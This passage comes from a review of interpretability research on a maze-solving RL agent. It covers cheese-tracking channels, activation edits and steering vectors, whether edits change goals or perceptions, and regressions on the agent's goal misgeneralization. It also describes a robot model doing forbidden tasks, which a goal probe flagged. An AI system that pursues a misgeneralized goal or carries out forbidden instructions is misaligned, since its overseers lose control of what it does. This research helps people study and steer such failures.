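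Mini and colleagues edited activations just after the eighth convolutional layer, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Each activation corresponds to a patch of maze about one and a half squares wide. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect a region of about 10 by 10 activations in a channel, and cheese in a corner only 5 by 5. In a large maze, no activation at this layer can depend on both the cheese and a mouse at the far end. The layer can therefore register where the cheese is but can't contain a finished route to it, so later layers have to compute which way to step.

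### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer first looked through the channels in this layer whose activations differed depending on whether the maze contained cheese, and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect. Grietzer and Turner then went through all 128 channels while moving the cheese around, and picked out eleven whose region of high activation moved with it.

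The eleven channels contain 2,816 activations, or 8.6% of the layer, few enough to count as localized. But they were picked by eye, with no numerical threshold for what counts as tracking the cheese, and this method might miss channels that encode the cheese's position in a form a person wouldn't recognize. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also inspected this network by eye, but at other layers. In the first layer they saw channels for walls, paths and corners. In a layer of the next block, several channels were active near the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. They wondered whether the network was ignoring the cheese at that stage or the grid was too coarse to show it.

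*Exploring shard like behavior* reports that probes on most layers could tell perfectly whether a maze contained cheese, and that deeper in the network a single activation seemed to be enough. This was an easy task, because the mazes had no inner walls and the probes only had to detect cheese, not locate it. Still, information about the cheese clearly isn't confined to eleven channels at one layer, and those eleven may just be the easiest to see.

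### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues proposed that the eleven channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's position. If so, replacing their values with those from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the other maze has its cheese somewhere else, the mouse should act as though its own cheese had moved there. They tested this by resampling the eleven channels from a second maze and leaving the other 117 unchanged.

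Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore influence the mouse, and much of that influence depends on where the cheese is. The 11% means that something else about the second maze, perhaps its walls, also affects the mouse's choice. Mini and colleagues accepted that the channels weakly affect behaviour in other ways.

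It is hard to say whether 40% is a lot, because even a perfectly successful swap can leave the action unchanged. This happens if the mouse would have gone up at the fork anyway and the new cheese location is also up, or if the mouse would ignore cheese in either place. The natural comparison is how often moving the real cheese to the new location changes the action, but the paper doesn't give that figure.

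Mini and colleagues also computed how much the swap changed the action probabilities for every open square in 30 mazes, and averaged the results. As a control, they did the same with eleven of the other channels, chosen at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

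The location of the cheese makes little difference for the random channels, as expected. It does make a difference for the cheese-tracking channels, but the effect is much less clear than at the forks. About 70% of the disturbance remains even when the cheese is in the same place. That figure should be close to zero if these channels carried only the cheese's position, but it is higher than for the random channels.

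Mini and colleagues said these results were somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. One explanation they offered is that the channels they picked had unusually large effects on the actions in general, and results for single channels fit this. Swapping channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same location and 0.31% when it was in a different one. Swapping channel 52, which was chosen at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

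They also noted that the average doesn't show where the changes occur. In a maze with 100 open squares, a complete reversal at one fork and no change at the other squares averages 1%. That reversal would send the mouse somewhere else, whereas a 1% change at every square would hardly matter. The result at the forks suggests that at least some of the changes were at squares that affect the mouse's route.

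### Setting one activation by hand

When real cheese is on the screen, channel 55 has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 in most other places. Mini and colleagues chose one activation in this channel, set it to 5.5 at every step, and let the network finish its computation as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation, although they had changed only one of 32,768 activations.

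The researchers tried a range of values by hand on a single maze and kept the one that worked best, 5.5. This is about nine times the value that real cheese produces, which makes it harder to infer from the edit how later layers use the channel in normal runs.

The rest of the channel seems to matter little. When the team replaced all its other values with −0.2, redirection worked about as well as before. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the channel's high values at the cheese's location.

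The same kind of edit had a similar effect in channel 88, but in channel 42 it seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right. Channel 42 therefore looks more like the input to a heuristic that applies only in some areas than like one of eleven interchangeable copies of a stored target. The team had not worked out how the later layers use any of these channels.

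### Measuring how well redirection works

To put a number on redirection, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. It takes the shortest path from the mouse's starting square to the target and looks up the probability that the network gives to the correct action at each step. If the path has t steps, with probabilities p₁ to pₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

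Suppose the target is three steps away and the correct actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The chance that the mouse walks straight to the target is their product, 0.216. The score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring badly just because they are distant. If the target is six steps away and each correct action has a probability of 0.6, the chance of walking straight there is under 5%, but the score is still 0.6.

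This makes the score a poor guide to how often the mouse arrives. For example, suppose the mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.95 at 19 steps of a 20-step path, and with probability 0.01 at the remaining step, a fork. It will walk straight to the target about 0.4% of the time, yet the score is 0.76. The score also doesn't require the mouse to stop at the target, so a square that it passes on the way to the corner can score well without any redirection. Pauses and backward steps, however, lower the score even if the mouse eventually reaches the target.

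For these measurements, Mini and colleagues removed the real cheese and aimed the edits at each open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to 1.0 raised the average to 0.695. If the mouse took each step of a ten-step path with those probabilities, it would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. Actual scores vary widely from square to square, so these percentages only illustrate how a small difference in the score compounds along a path.

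The edit to eleven channels is also more convincing, because its value of 1.0 is much closer than 5.5 to what real cheese produces in channel 55. A third version set seven of the channels to 2.3. Editing more channels worked better overall, even though edits to fewer channels used larger values. All three versions worked less well in larger mazes.

Such an improvement fits the weak version of the separable-goal view. On that view, editing every copy of the target should work as well as moving the real cheese, but placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they hadn't found.

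Undiscovered copies of the cheese's location may explain why the edits have less effect than real cheese, especially since probes can detect cheese almost everywhere in the network. But the edits also imitate cheese crudely. They change one activation per channel, whereas real cheese changes a whole patch in each channel, in a pattern that the later layers have learned to use. Swapping in all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target would reproduce that pattern. If the path scores still fell short of those for real cheese, the case for undiscovered copies would be stronger.

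### Why some parts of the maze are harder to reach

The edits work best for target squares near the route from the starting square to the top-right corner. With seven channels edited, the average score over 100 mazes was about 0.9 for squares on this route, fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it, and levelled off at around 0.2 beyond that. A mouse that chose among its five actions (the four directions and staying still) with equal probability would also score 0.2. The edit raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network, but a score near 0.2 on a long path means that the mouse almost never walks straight to the target.

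The edit accounts for only part of the 0.9, because the unedited mouse tends to take this route anyway. Trim and Grayston found that with no cheese in the maze, the network assigned a probability of more than 80% to moving up. To check that this wasn't just a general bias toward moving up, they built a maze where the route to the corner started with a step to the left, and the network assigned 96% to moving left. An edit that targets a square off the route has to overcome this tendency wherever the paths separate.

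Mini and colleagues' examples show the same pattern. In some mazes, the edit didn't change the most probable path, and the mouse went to the top right as usual. When asked about particular corners, Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, though he had not calculated the rates. If his guesses are roughly right, the edits fall well short of the three quarters of mazes that his forecasting question required.

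With natural activations swapped in from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse still went to the top right in most of the examples. This suggests that the unnatural size of the hand-made edit is not the main reason for the failures.

Real cheese in the bottom right often fails to attract the mouse too. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, an independent study of the same network, placed cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares. The mouse found it in only 40% of them, and in 25 by 25 mazes the success rate was extremely low. So when an edit fails to send the mouse there, it may still have changed the stored position as intended, and later layers may give little weight to cheese in that area.

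This fits the heuristics view better than a goal slot, since editing a goal slot should work for any place the mouse can reach. But the mouse may never have learned to cross a large maze to the bottom right corner, because the cheese was never there in training mazes larger than 5 by 5 squares. If it hasn't, the failures there would reflect a gap in its navigation and would be weaker evidence against a goal slot.

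The same study also found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions instead of places. In mazes with cheese in the training region, a high total in channel 121 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high total no longer meant this, but at forks in large mazes the mouse still went up in about 95% of such cases. Setting channel 121 to zero in the mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. The channel therefore pushes the mouse upward, which usually does harm in those mazes.

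Other channels in that layer seem to favour right, left or down. Editing them could change the mouse's next step, but a channel for "up" doesn't encode a position that could be edited. If the network has an editable target, it must be at an earlier stage, such as the layer that Mini and colleagues studied.

### Attempts on other agents

Later researchers have rebuilt the maze task and tried similar edits on other agents, but none of the studies below repeats the channel 55 edit on a newly trained maze network. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recreated the task in new code, using fixed-size mazes with randomly placed blocks as walls. It studies how to train agents that don't misgeneralize, so it provides evidence about the task but not the channels.

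The closest follow-up is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. The agent it studies plays Heist, collecting a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching the gem. Its network has only five convolutional layers, which made it easier to study. If it worked like the maze network, it might have had a separate set of channels tracking each object.

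The same channels responded to all four objects. The author placed each object in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the average activation of each channel as the agent approached. The curves for the different objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next, but their activation levels differed. The network seemed to distinguish the objects by how strongly the same channels activated.

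The author then tried to redirect the agent by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, the unedited agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout the last convolutional layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, but there was no way to know in advance which number would select which object. No edit to this layer selected the gem more than 3% of the time, while editing the first layer selected it 50% of the time.

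The thesis offers a partial explanation. Strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects the objects there. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This doesn't explain why subtracting a number sends the agent to the red key, and the author is unsure why it does.

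The author used this idea to make a more precise edit, setting the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm in every test, and it still avoided the zeroed regions when the author shuffled the objects among the arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of those regions. This is cleaner evidence of redirection than the 5.5 edit, because these activations are sometimes zero in normal play. However, the agent only had to choose among four short arms, so the test provides little evidence about finding a route through a large maze. Setting single activations to high values, as in the cheese experiment, also worked, but most of the successful values were far above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

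*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a less successful attempt in Craftax, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million parameters. The author trained probes to read several goals the agent might be pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the screen and the agent's inventory often make the best next action obvious. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

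Changing the weights worked much better. The author trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transferred some of the changed weights back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. The author thinks the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, which an edit can strengthen or weaken, but no general mechanism that would accept an arbitrary new goal.

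The activation edits failed in Craftax, but that doesn't rule out a stored goal, since the agent might represent one in a form these probes couldn't detect. The two games also differ in what an agent needs to represent. A mouse that approaches cheese in many different places must register the cheese's position somehow. A goal such as gathering coal isn't tied to one place, so a Craftax agent could pursue it by reacting to whatever coal is nearby, without storing anything that works like channel 55.

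## Whether the edits change the agent's goal or what it perceives

The edit to channel 55 may have changed where the mouse perceives cheese without changing its goal. That channel is normally high where cheese is on the screen, so a high value elsewhere could send the mouse toward cheese that isn't there, much as a wax copy in a corner of the maze could fool it. If so, the edit shows only that the network has a variable for the cheese's position, which it needs whether or not it has a goal slot.

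Readers raised this objection soon after the maze team published its first results. The team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's location if the maze has cheese. Under this definition, editing the stored position is one way of editing the motivation.

The definition is coherent, but it gives up much of what made a goal slot interesting. Someone who can only change what an agent perceives has to find a false perception that leads the agent to the desired behaviour while it pursues its existing goal. That is easy when the desired behaviour is walking to a certain square, but for an agent that makes complicated plans, there may be no false perception that would make it do something like tidy a kitchen. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over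 such agents.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues made another kind of edit that helps to test the objection. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese. The difference between the two sets of activations, called the cheese vector, covers the whole layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They subtracted the same vector at every step while the mouse moved through the maze with the cheese still on the screen.

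It might seem obvious that this would make the mouse ignore the cheese. Let A(cheese, s) be the activations when the mouse is on square s, and A(none, s) the activations in the same maze without cheese. On the starting square, the edit gives

A(cheese, start) − [A(cheese, start) − A(none, start)] = A(none, start),

so the rest of the network computes exactly what it would if there were no cheese. On any other square s, the result is A(none, s) only if the cheese changes the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is. Suppose the cheese raises one activation from 0.2 to 1.0 when the mouse is at the start, but from 0.2 to 1.5 when the mouse is next to the cheese. Subtracting 0.8 in the second case leaves 0.7, so part of the cheese's effect remains.

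Subtracting the vector is exactly equivalent to erasing the cheese from the picture if the cheese is more than about 16 squares, horizontally or vertically, from both the mouse's starting square and its current square. At that distance, no activation in this layer depends on both the mouse and the cheese. In smaller mazes the two are always closer than this, so the equivalence was not guaranteed there.

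In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured what the mouse did at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of stepping toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping toward the corner rose substantially, while the probability of staying still or turning back hardly changed. The mouse could still find its way around, but it mostly ignored the cheese.

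Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disturb the network. A stricter control would add random numbers only around the cheese, because the cheese vector is zero everywhere else.

### Wanting cheese less or failing to see it

The team first hypothesized that the vector encoded a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. But adding it to the activations in the same 100 mazes had almost no effect, and changing the strength of the edit made no appreciable difference. The mouse already tended to go to the cheese, which limited how much the probability of it doing so could rise. Still, that probability was below 0.81 in about half of the mazes, so this limit can't be the whole explanation.

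The result makes more sense if the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would strengthen a signal that is already there. Turner found at least one exception, a maze in which adding the vector did attract the mouse to the cheese, but this was in a different network, trained with cheese in the top-right six-by-six block.

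The cheese vector from one maze worked in a maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place, but it had no effect in another maze with the cheese elsewhere. A general motivation should have worked there too. The vector often worked when the cheese was up to two squares from its original position in each direction. Given how coarse this layer's grid is, that is roughly the precision expected of a signal for cheese at a certain place on the screen.

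Mini and colleagues also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse's behaviour was almost the same at every square in two of their examples, but it differed in a third, a simple U-shaped maze. They concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but not a complete account. The U-shaped maze may be an exception because the mouse is never far from the cheese there, so subtracting the vector doesn't necessarily reproduce the activations of a maze without cheese.

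Turner tried the same method on the other fourteen networks, having predicted with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way to reach cheese, although the result for the n = 2 network was somewhat ambiguous because that network rarely did so.

One reader suggested trying the subtraction at every layer. Subtracting at the pixel level erases the cheese, so the method should keep working in successive layers until the network starts to combine the cheese's position with the route. The layer where it stopped working would help show where perception ends. A member of the team recalled that only the layer they chose had given good results, but had not checked recently. This is surprising for the earliest layers, where each activation depends on so few pixels that subtracting the vector should be almost the same as erasing the cheese.

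### An attraction to an empty corner

The top-right corner usually has no object in it, so an edit that attracts the mouse there seems more likely to change its goal. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when the open squares extended closer to the corner of the screen. Turner therefore copied a maze and added a corridor leading to that corner. With the mouse at the start in both versions, he subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the copy to get the top-right vector.

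Adding this vector made the mouse go all the way to the corner in several mazes where it had stopped at a dead end. Mini and colleagues found that it raised the probability of stepping toward the corner at the forks in 100 mazes. In Turner's main example, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. Behaviour stayed roughly reasonable even at ten times the vector, but at twenty times the mouse tended to go down or left. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect.

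Mini and colleagues suggested that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right and that the vector raises this priority. But adding the vector is very similar to drawing a corridor on the screen. Although the corner is empty, the corridor is visible, so the same arithmetic applies as for the cheese. On the starting square of the original maze, adding the vector gives exactly the activations the network would have if the corridor were there. The same is true on any other square if both that square and the starting square are far enough from the corridor. The vector is also zero except near the new corridor, because other activations in this layer can't depend on the corridor.

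A false corridor could change the mouse's destination without changing what it values. One reader illustrated this with an imaginary agent that values a square by its column number plus its row number, with 10 extra points for cheese. Suppose the best square it can reach near the top right is in column 20 and row 12, worth 32. Cheese in column 14 and row 10 is worth 34, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the agent then falsely perceives a corridor to the corner at column 25 and row 25, which is worth 50, it heads there instead.

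Turner's attempts to transfer the vector also fit this explanation. The vector from one maze attracted the mouse to the top-right corner of another. In a third maze, it made the mouse go up and then right, though not quite to the corner. But when he added the vector from a three-by-three maze to a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the centre of the screen, so the top-right corner of a three-by-three maze is near the centre too. The vector therefore seems to mark a place on the screen. If it had made the mouse favour the top right of any maze, the mouse should have gone to the larger maze's top-right corner.

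The failure of subtraction is weaker evidence. If the network already represents a wall where the corridor would be, removing the signal for a corridor may change nothing. But many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so lowering an activation from 0 to −1 may have no effect on later layers, whatever that activation encodes. Turner said he didn't know why subtraction failed.

Mini and colleagues also combined the two vectors. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They were surprised that the edits did not interfere with each other. But unless the cheese is near the corner, the two vectors mostly change different activations, so there is little opportunity for them to interfere at this layer. The lack of interference is therefore weak evidence that the network has two separate goals, each with its own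 strength.

False perceptions account for most of the results in these experiments. The activations near the corridor could also encode how attractive that place is, and the cheese channels could mark cheese as something to approach, but the experiments don't require either explanation.

### Edits that are larger than anything in normal play

A second objection is that the edits were unusually large. The value of 5.5 in channel 55 was far above normal, as were most of the single-activation values that redirected the Heist agent. The later layers were never trained on such inputs, so a large edit might move the mouse through a mechanism that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour. Turner himself wondered why adding vectors didn't "break all kinds of internal computations".

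Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied this problem in language models. They began with a case where they could check what the model did with an edited value. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged.

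If the model used the edited bit, its next answer should have been the result of applying the next move to the flipped value. This happened in 80% of tests in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. The edit had therefore changed a value that the model then used in its computation, rather than simply pushing the model toward one answer.

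The researchers then tested a common kind of steering vector, made by averaging the outputs of selected parts of the network over prompts that demonstrate a task. The model Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. The test prompts had scrambled examples, which made the task unclear. As a reference, they repeatedly replaced the activations at the end of the prompt, from the chosen layer onward, with those from a prompt with correct examples. The table gives the effect of each single-layer edit as a percentage of the reference effect.

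| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations with those from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They worked without recreating the activations the model has at that layer when it performs the task normally. In Qwen, several other meaningful directions of the same size worked at least as well, including a steering vector for a different task. Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering was effective there, so the results don't show how common this is.

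These findings give reason to doubt that the 5.5 edit shows how the maze agent normally behaves. They are less of a problem for the cheese vector, which is constructed to be the size of a natural difference. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels provides better evidence still, because it changed the mouse's choice at many forks using only values from ordinary mazes. The comparable edit in the language models replaced activations at one layer with natural ones and had almost no effect.

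The architecture may partly explain the difference. In the language models, the researchers replaced activations only at the end of the prompt, and later layers could still draw on the scrambled examples earlier in the text. In the maze network, all information about the maze passes through the edited layer, so replacing the whole layer would be the same as showing the network another maze. Resampling also leaves some doubt, because it may create a mixture of channels that no ordinary maze would produce.

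Shih and colleagues' stricter criterion requires later computation to treat the edited value as what it represents. In a maze, if the edited position stays the same while the mouse moves, the mouse's next step should change so that it still leads there. The one-activation edit seems to meet this criterion in many mazes. The researchers kept the same activation high throughout, and the mouse went up, right or left as the route required, which a constant push in one direction would not have produced.

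But the better an edit passes this test, the more it resembles real cheese, and the easier it is to explain as a false perception. Resampling shows that the network uses the stored position in normal play, which largely answers the objection about size but does not weaken the objection about perception.

### Separating perception from goal

If an edit changed the mouse's goal, the mouse would still detect where the cheese is but would head for something else, without perceiving a false corridor or any other illusion. In the maze network, the place to look for such a change is probably between the layer with the cheese channels and the last convolutional layer, which has channels for directions. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* notes that the "up" channel in that last layer is high only around the mouse's own location, wherever the cheese is. If part of the network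 chooses between the cheese and the corner, it should act after the network has detected both and before it has selected a direction.

Researchers would need to measure what the agent perceives as well as where it goes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a language model that moved through a grid toward a goal square. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and found that its actions were broadly consistent with this map. It would help to compare an edited mouse's route with the map in its activations in a similar way. If the route made no sense in the real maze but fit that map, the edit would have changed the mouse's perception.

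*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an experiment that changed an agent's surroundings but not its goal, which the agent receives as an input. The researchers made a patch of the environment match the goal in the agent's internal representation. The agent often took a detour into this patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. An agent can therefore walk to the wrong place because that place resembles its goal, and the perception objection is that the mouse may be doing the same.

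Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, came closer to editing the goal alone. They studied OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their ten simulated tasks all share the same scene, so only the instruction determines what the robot should do. When the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations for the instruction's words at layer 8, the robot carried out a different task in 12 of 18 trials. A false perception of the scene can't explain this, because they did not edit the activations for the image.

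Between layers 12 and 20, fixed vectors and one-time replacements of activations redirected the robot in none of 158 trials. At layer 24, the researchers redirected the robot in 15 of 18 trials by replacing the activations for every part of the action as the model produced it. Without these repeated replacements, the model's later steps could draw on the unedited instruction again.

Even so, the edit at layer 8 may have changed how the model read its instruction, which is also a kind of perception. Results from trials in which the instruction forbade a task make this more plausible. The robot did the forbidden task in 79% of these trials and completed none of the tasks in the rest, but a monitor based on the researchers' goal probe raised an alarm in all of them. The probe apparently detected which task the instruction named, regardless of what the robot went on to do.

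An experiment on a maze agent could avoid this problem by signalling the goal in two ways. Every training maze would contain cheese and a star in random places, and only one of them would earn reward. In some mazes the colour of the border would show which one, and in others a symbol beside the maze would. Researchers would look for activations that differ between mazes that reward cheese and mazes that reward the star in the same way under both signals. They would then copy those activations from a maze where the border colour signals the star into a maze where the symbol signals cheese.

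If the mouse then went to the star, a misread border could not explain it, because the second maze has no coloured border. Probes should still detect the cheese, the star and the symbol correctly. Moving the star should change the mouse's route, and moving the cheese should not, unless the cheese is in the way. If the mouse has a goal slot, the swap should work wherever the mouse can normally reach the star. If the mouse relies on context-bound heuristics, the swap should work in some parts of the maze and fail in others, even where the mouse easily reaches the star when given the real signal for it.

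## What decides between competing targets

In many test mazes, the mouse's route forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues call the square where the branches part the decision square. If the agent has a single objective, its choice there should depend on each target's value to it and distance from it. If it uses context-bound heuristics, the choice should depend on how closely the situation resembles those in which training rewarded each tendency.

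### What discounting predicts at a fork

An ideal reward-seeker would always choose the cheese, because the corner earns nothing. To give the single-objective account a better chance, suppose that training also left the agent with a fixed value V for reaching the corner. The cheese is worth 10, and the discount factor in training was 0.999 per step. At a decision square c steps from the cheese and k steps from the corner, this agent goes to the cheese if

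10 × 0.999^c > V × 0.999^k.

If V is 9, the cheese is the better target unless it is more than about 105 steps farther away than the corner. If V is 9.9, the cutoff is about 10 steps. The formula depends only on the difference in walking distance from the decision square to each target. It doesn't include straight-line distance or the walk from the start to the decision square, which delays both targets equally.

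The example also shows that distance should matter little to an agent that discounts so slowly. Walking distance can have a large effect on its choices only if the two targets are worth nearly the same or the agent discounts more steeply than its training did.

### Three distances that predict the choice

Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five block, which left 5,239 runs. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese gave an accuracy of 71.4%.

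They then fitted logistic regressions, which add up weighted features of a maze and convert the total into a probability that the mouse gets the cheese. Ten of the features were distances, and the table gives the accuracy of each on its own.

| Distance between | Straight line | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right five-by-five block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
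| Decision square and cheese | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right five-by-five block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The first six of these figures beat the baseline. When the researchers fitted all six distances together, three kept their negative coefficients, while the others shrank to almost nothing or changed sign. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right square in a straight line, when it was a long walk from the decision square, and when it was far from the decision square in a straight line. These three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, removing a little over a third of the baseline's errors.

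Part of the apparent effect of distance may not reflect how the mouse chooses between targets. All three distances tend to be greater in larger mazes, where the mouse may get lost more often, and the regression has no separate term for maze size. The mouse also picks its moves at random from the network's probabilities, so a longer walk gives it more chances to stray. To address this second problem, Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand, lengthening the walk to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. They then looked only at the first step from the decision square. The probability of stepping toward the cheese reliably fell, so walking distance affects the choice.

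The cheese's distance from the corner is the most useful of the three predictors. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%. This effect is hard to explain if the agent is discounting a fixed reward, since cheese should then be worth no more near the corner than anywhere else at the same walking distance. The heuristics view would predict the effect, because the cheese was always near the corner in training.

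Grietzer and Turner thought of a single objective that might produce the same pattern. The mouse would gain value each turn according to how near it was to the top right, plus a constant amount for being on the cheese's square, and it wouldn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Cheese near the corner would then be worth more because the mouse would expect to receive both there. They doubted that this model would predict the mouse's behaviour well but thought it deserved a proper test.

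### How well the straight-line effect holds up

Turner's prediction about straight-line distance held in the main regression, where straight-line distance had a coefficient of −0.516, compared with −0.577 for walking distance. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, but Grietzer and Turner had only low confidence in this effect in their longer analysis of the same data.

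The walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are hard to separate because they have a correlation of 0.886. Grietzer and Turner calculated that this overlap makes the variance of each coefficient more than four and a half times what it would be if the features were unrelated, which is above the usual warning level of four. The cheese's distance from the corner gives 77.3% accuracy by itself. Adding the walking distance raises this to 81.7%, adding the straight-line distance instead raises it to 81.9%, and adding both raises it to 82.4%, so adding either one gives most of the improvement.

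In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. Hand edits also helped little, because it is hard to change only the straight-line distance, and the few attempts gave mixed results. Turner later said he should not have made the effect a headline result.

Mini and colleagues also fitted a regression on the three distances for 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, including the main one. The coefficients for walking distance and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. In two of those nine, its magnitude was at most 0.045. Their regression sets a coefficient to exactly zero if the feature adds too little.

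With only about 550 mazes per network, these estimates are noisy. For the main network, the coefficient of straight-line distance was about twice that of walking distance in the small sample, but slightly smaller than that of walking distance in the full sample. The 13 networks therefore support two of the three effects well but do little to confirm the one Turner predicted. The statistical evidence against a simple discounting agent comes mainly from the effect of the cheese's closeness to the corner.

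The team set aside one result that may deserve more attention. Their first regression included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the top-right block, and the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when this distance was greater. They had expected the opposite, since a decision near the corner more closely resembles training. One reader replied that the result made sense if the corner competes with the cheese, because a more distant corner should attract the mouse less. Grietzer and Turner treated the effect as a statistical artifact because its sign depended on which other distances the regression included.

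The geometry of the mazes gives the reader's explanation some support. The mazes have no loops, so the walk from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square and has length c + k. In the regression on six distances, this length had a positive coefficient. Because c was already in the regression, any further effect of c + k must come from k, the walk from the decision square to the corner. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when the corner was a longer walk away, as the discounting formula predicts. Two competing heuristics could produce the same effect if the pull of the corner weakened with distance.

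### Mazes where the mouse reaches neither target

The regression records only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so it doesn't separate runs that ended in the top-right corner from runs that ended elsewhere. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze they often used, it settles on the right-hand side, well below the top-right block. The team first dismissed such cases as exceptions to a pattern of two goals, but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

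Turner argued from the way this network was trained that it had learned several goals that are active in different situations, and that some of them would not maximize reward alone. During training, the cheese could be on any open square in a five-by-five block, so going to the corner would often not have earned the reward. That makes it hard to explain the corner-seeking as one of several goals that fit the training reward equally well. But a tendency to head for the top right would bring the mouse close to the cheese, and a tendency to approach nearby cheese would then lead the mouse to it.

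This explains the corner-seeking better than it explains why the mouse sometimes stops halfway up the right-hand side. The mouse could have a third target, or its pull toward the corner could depend on the maze's layout. Adding the top-right vector made the mouse continue to the corner in several mazes where it had stopped short, which suggests that the pull depends on layout.

### Keys that the agent does not need

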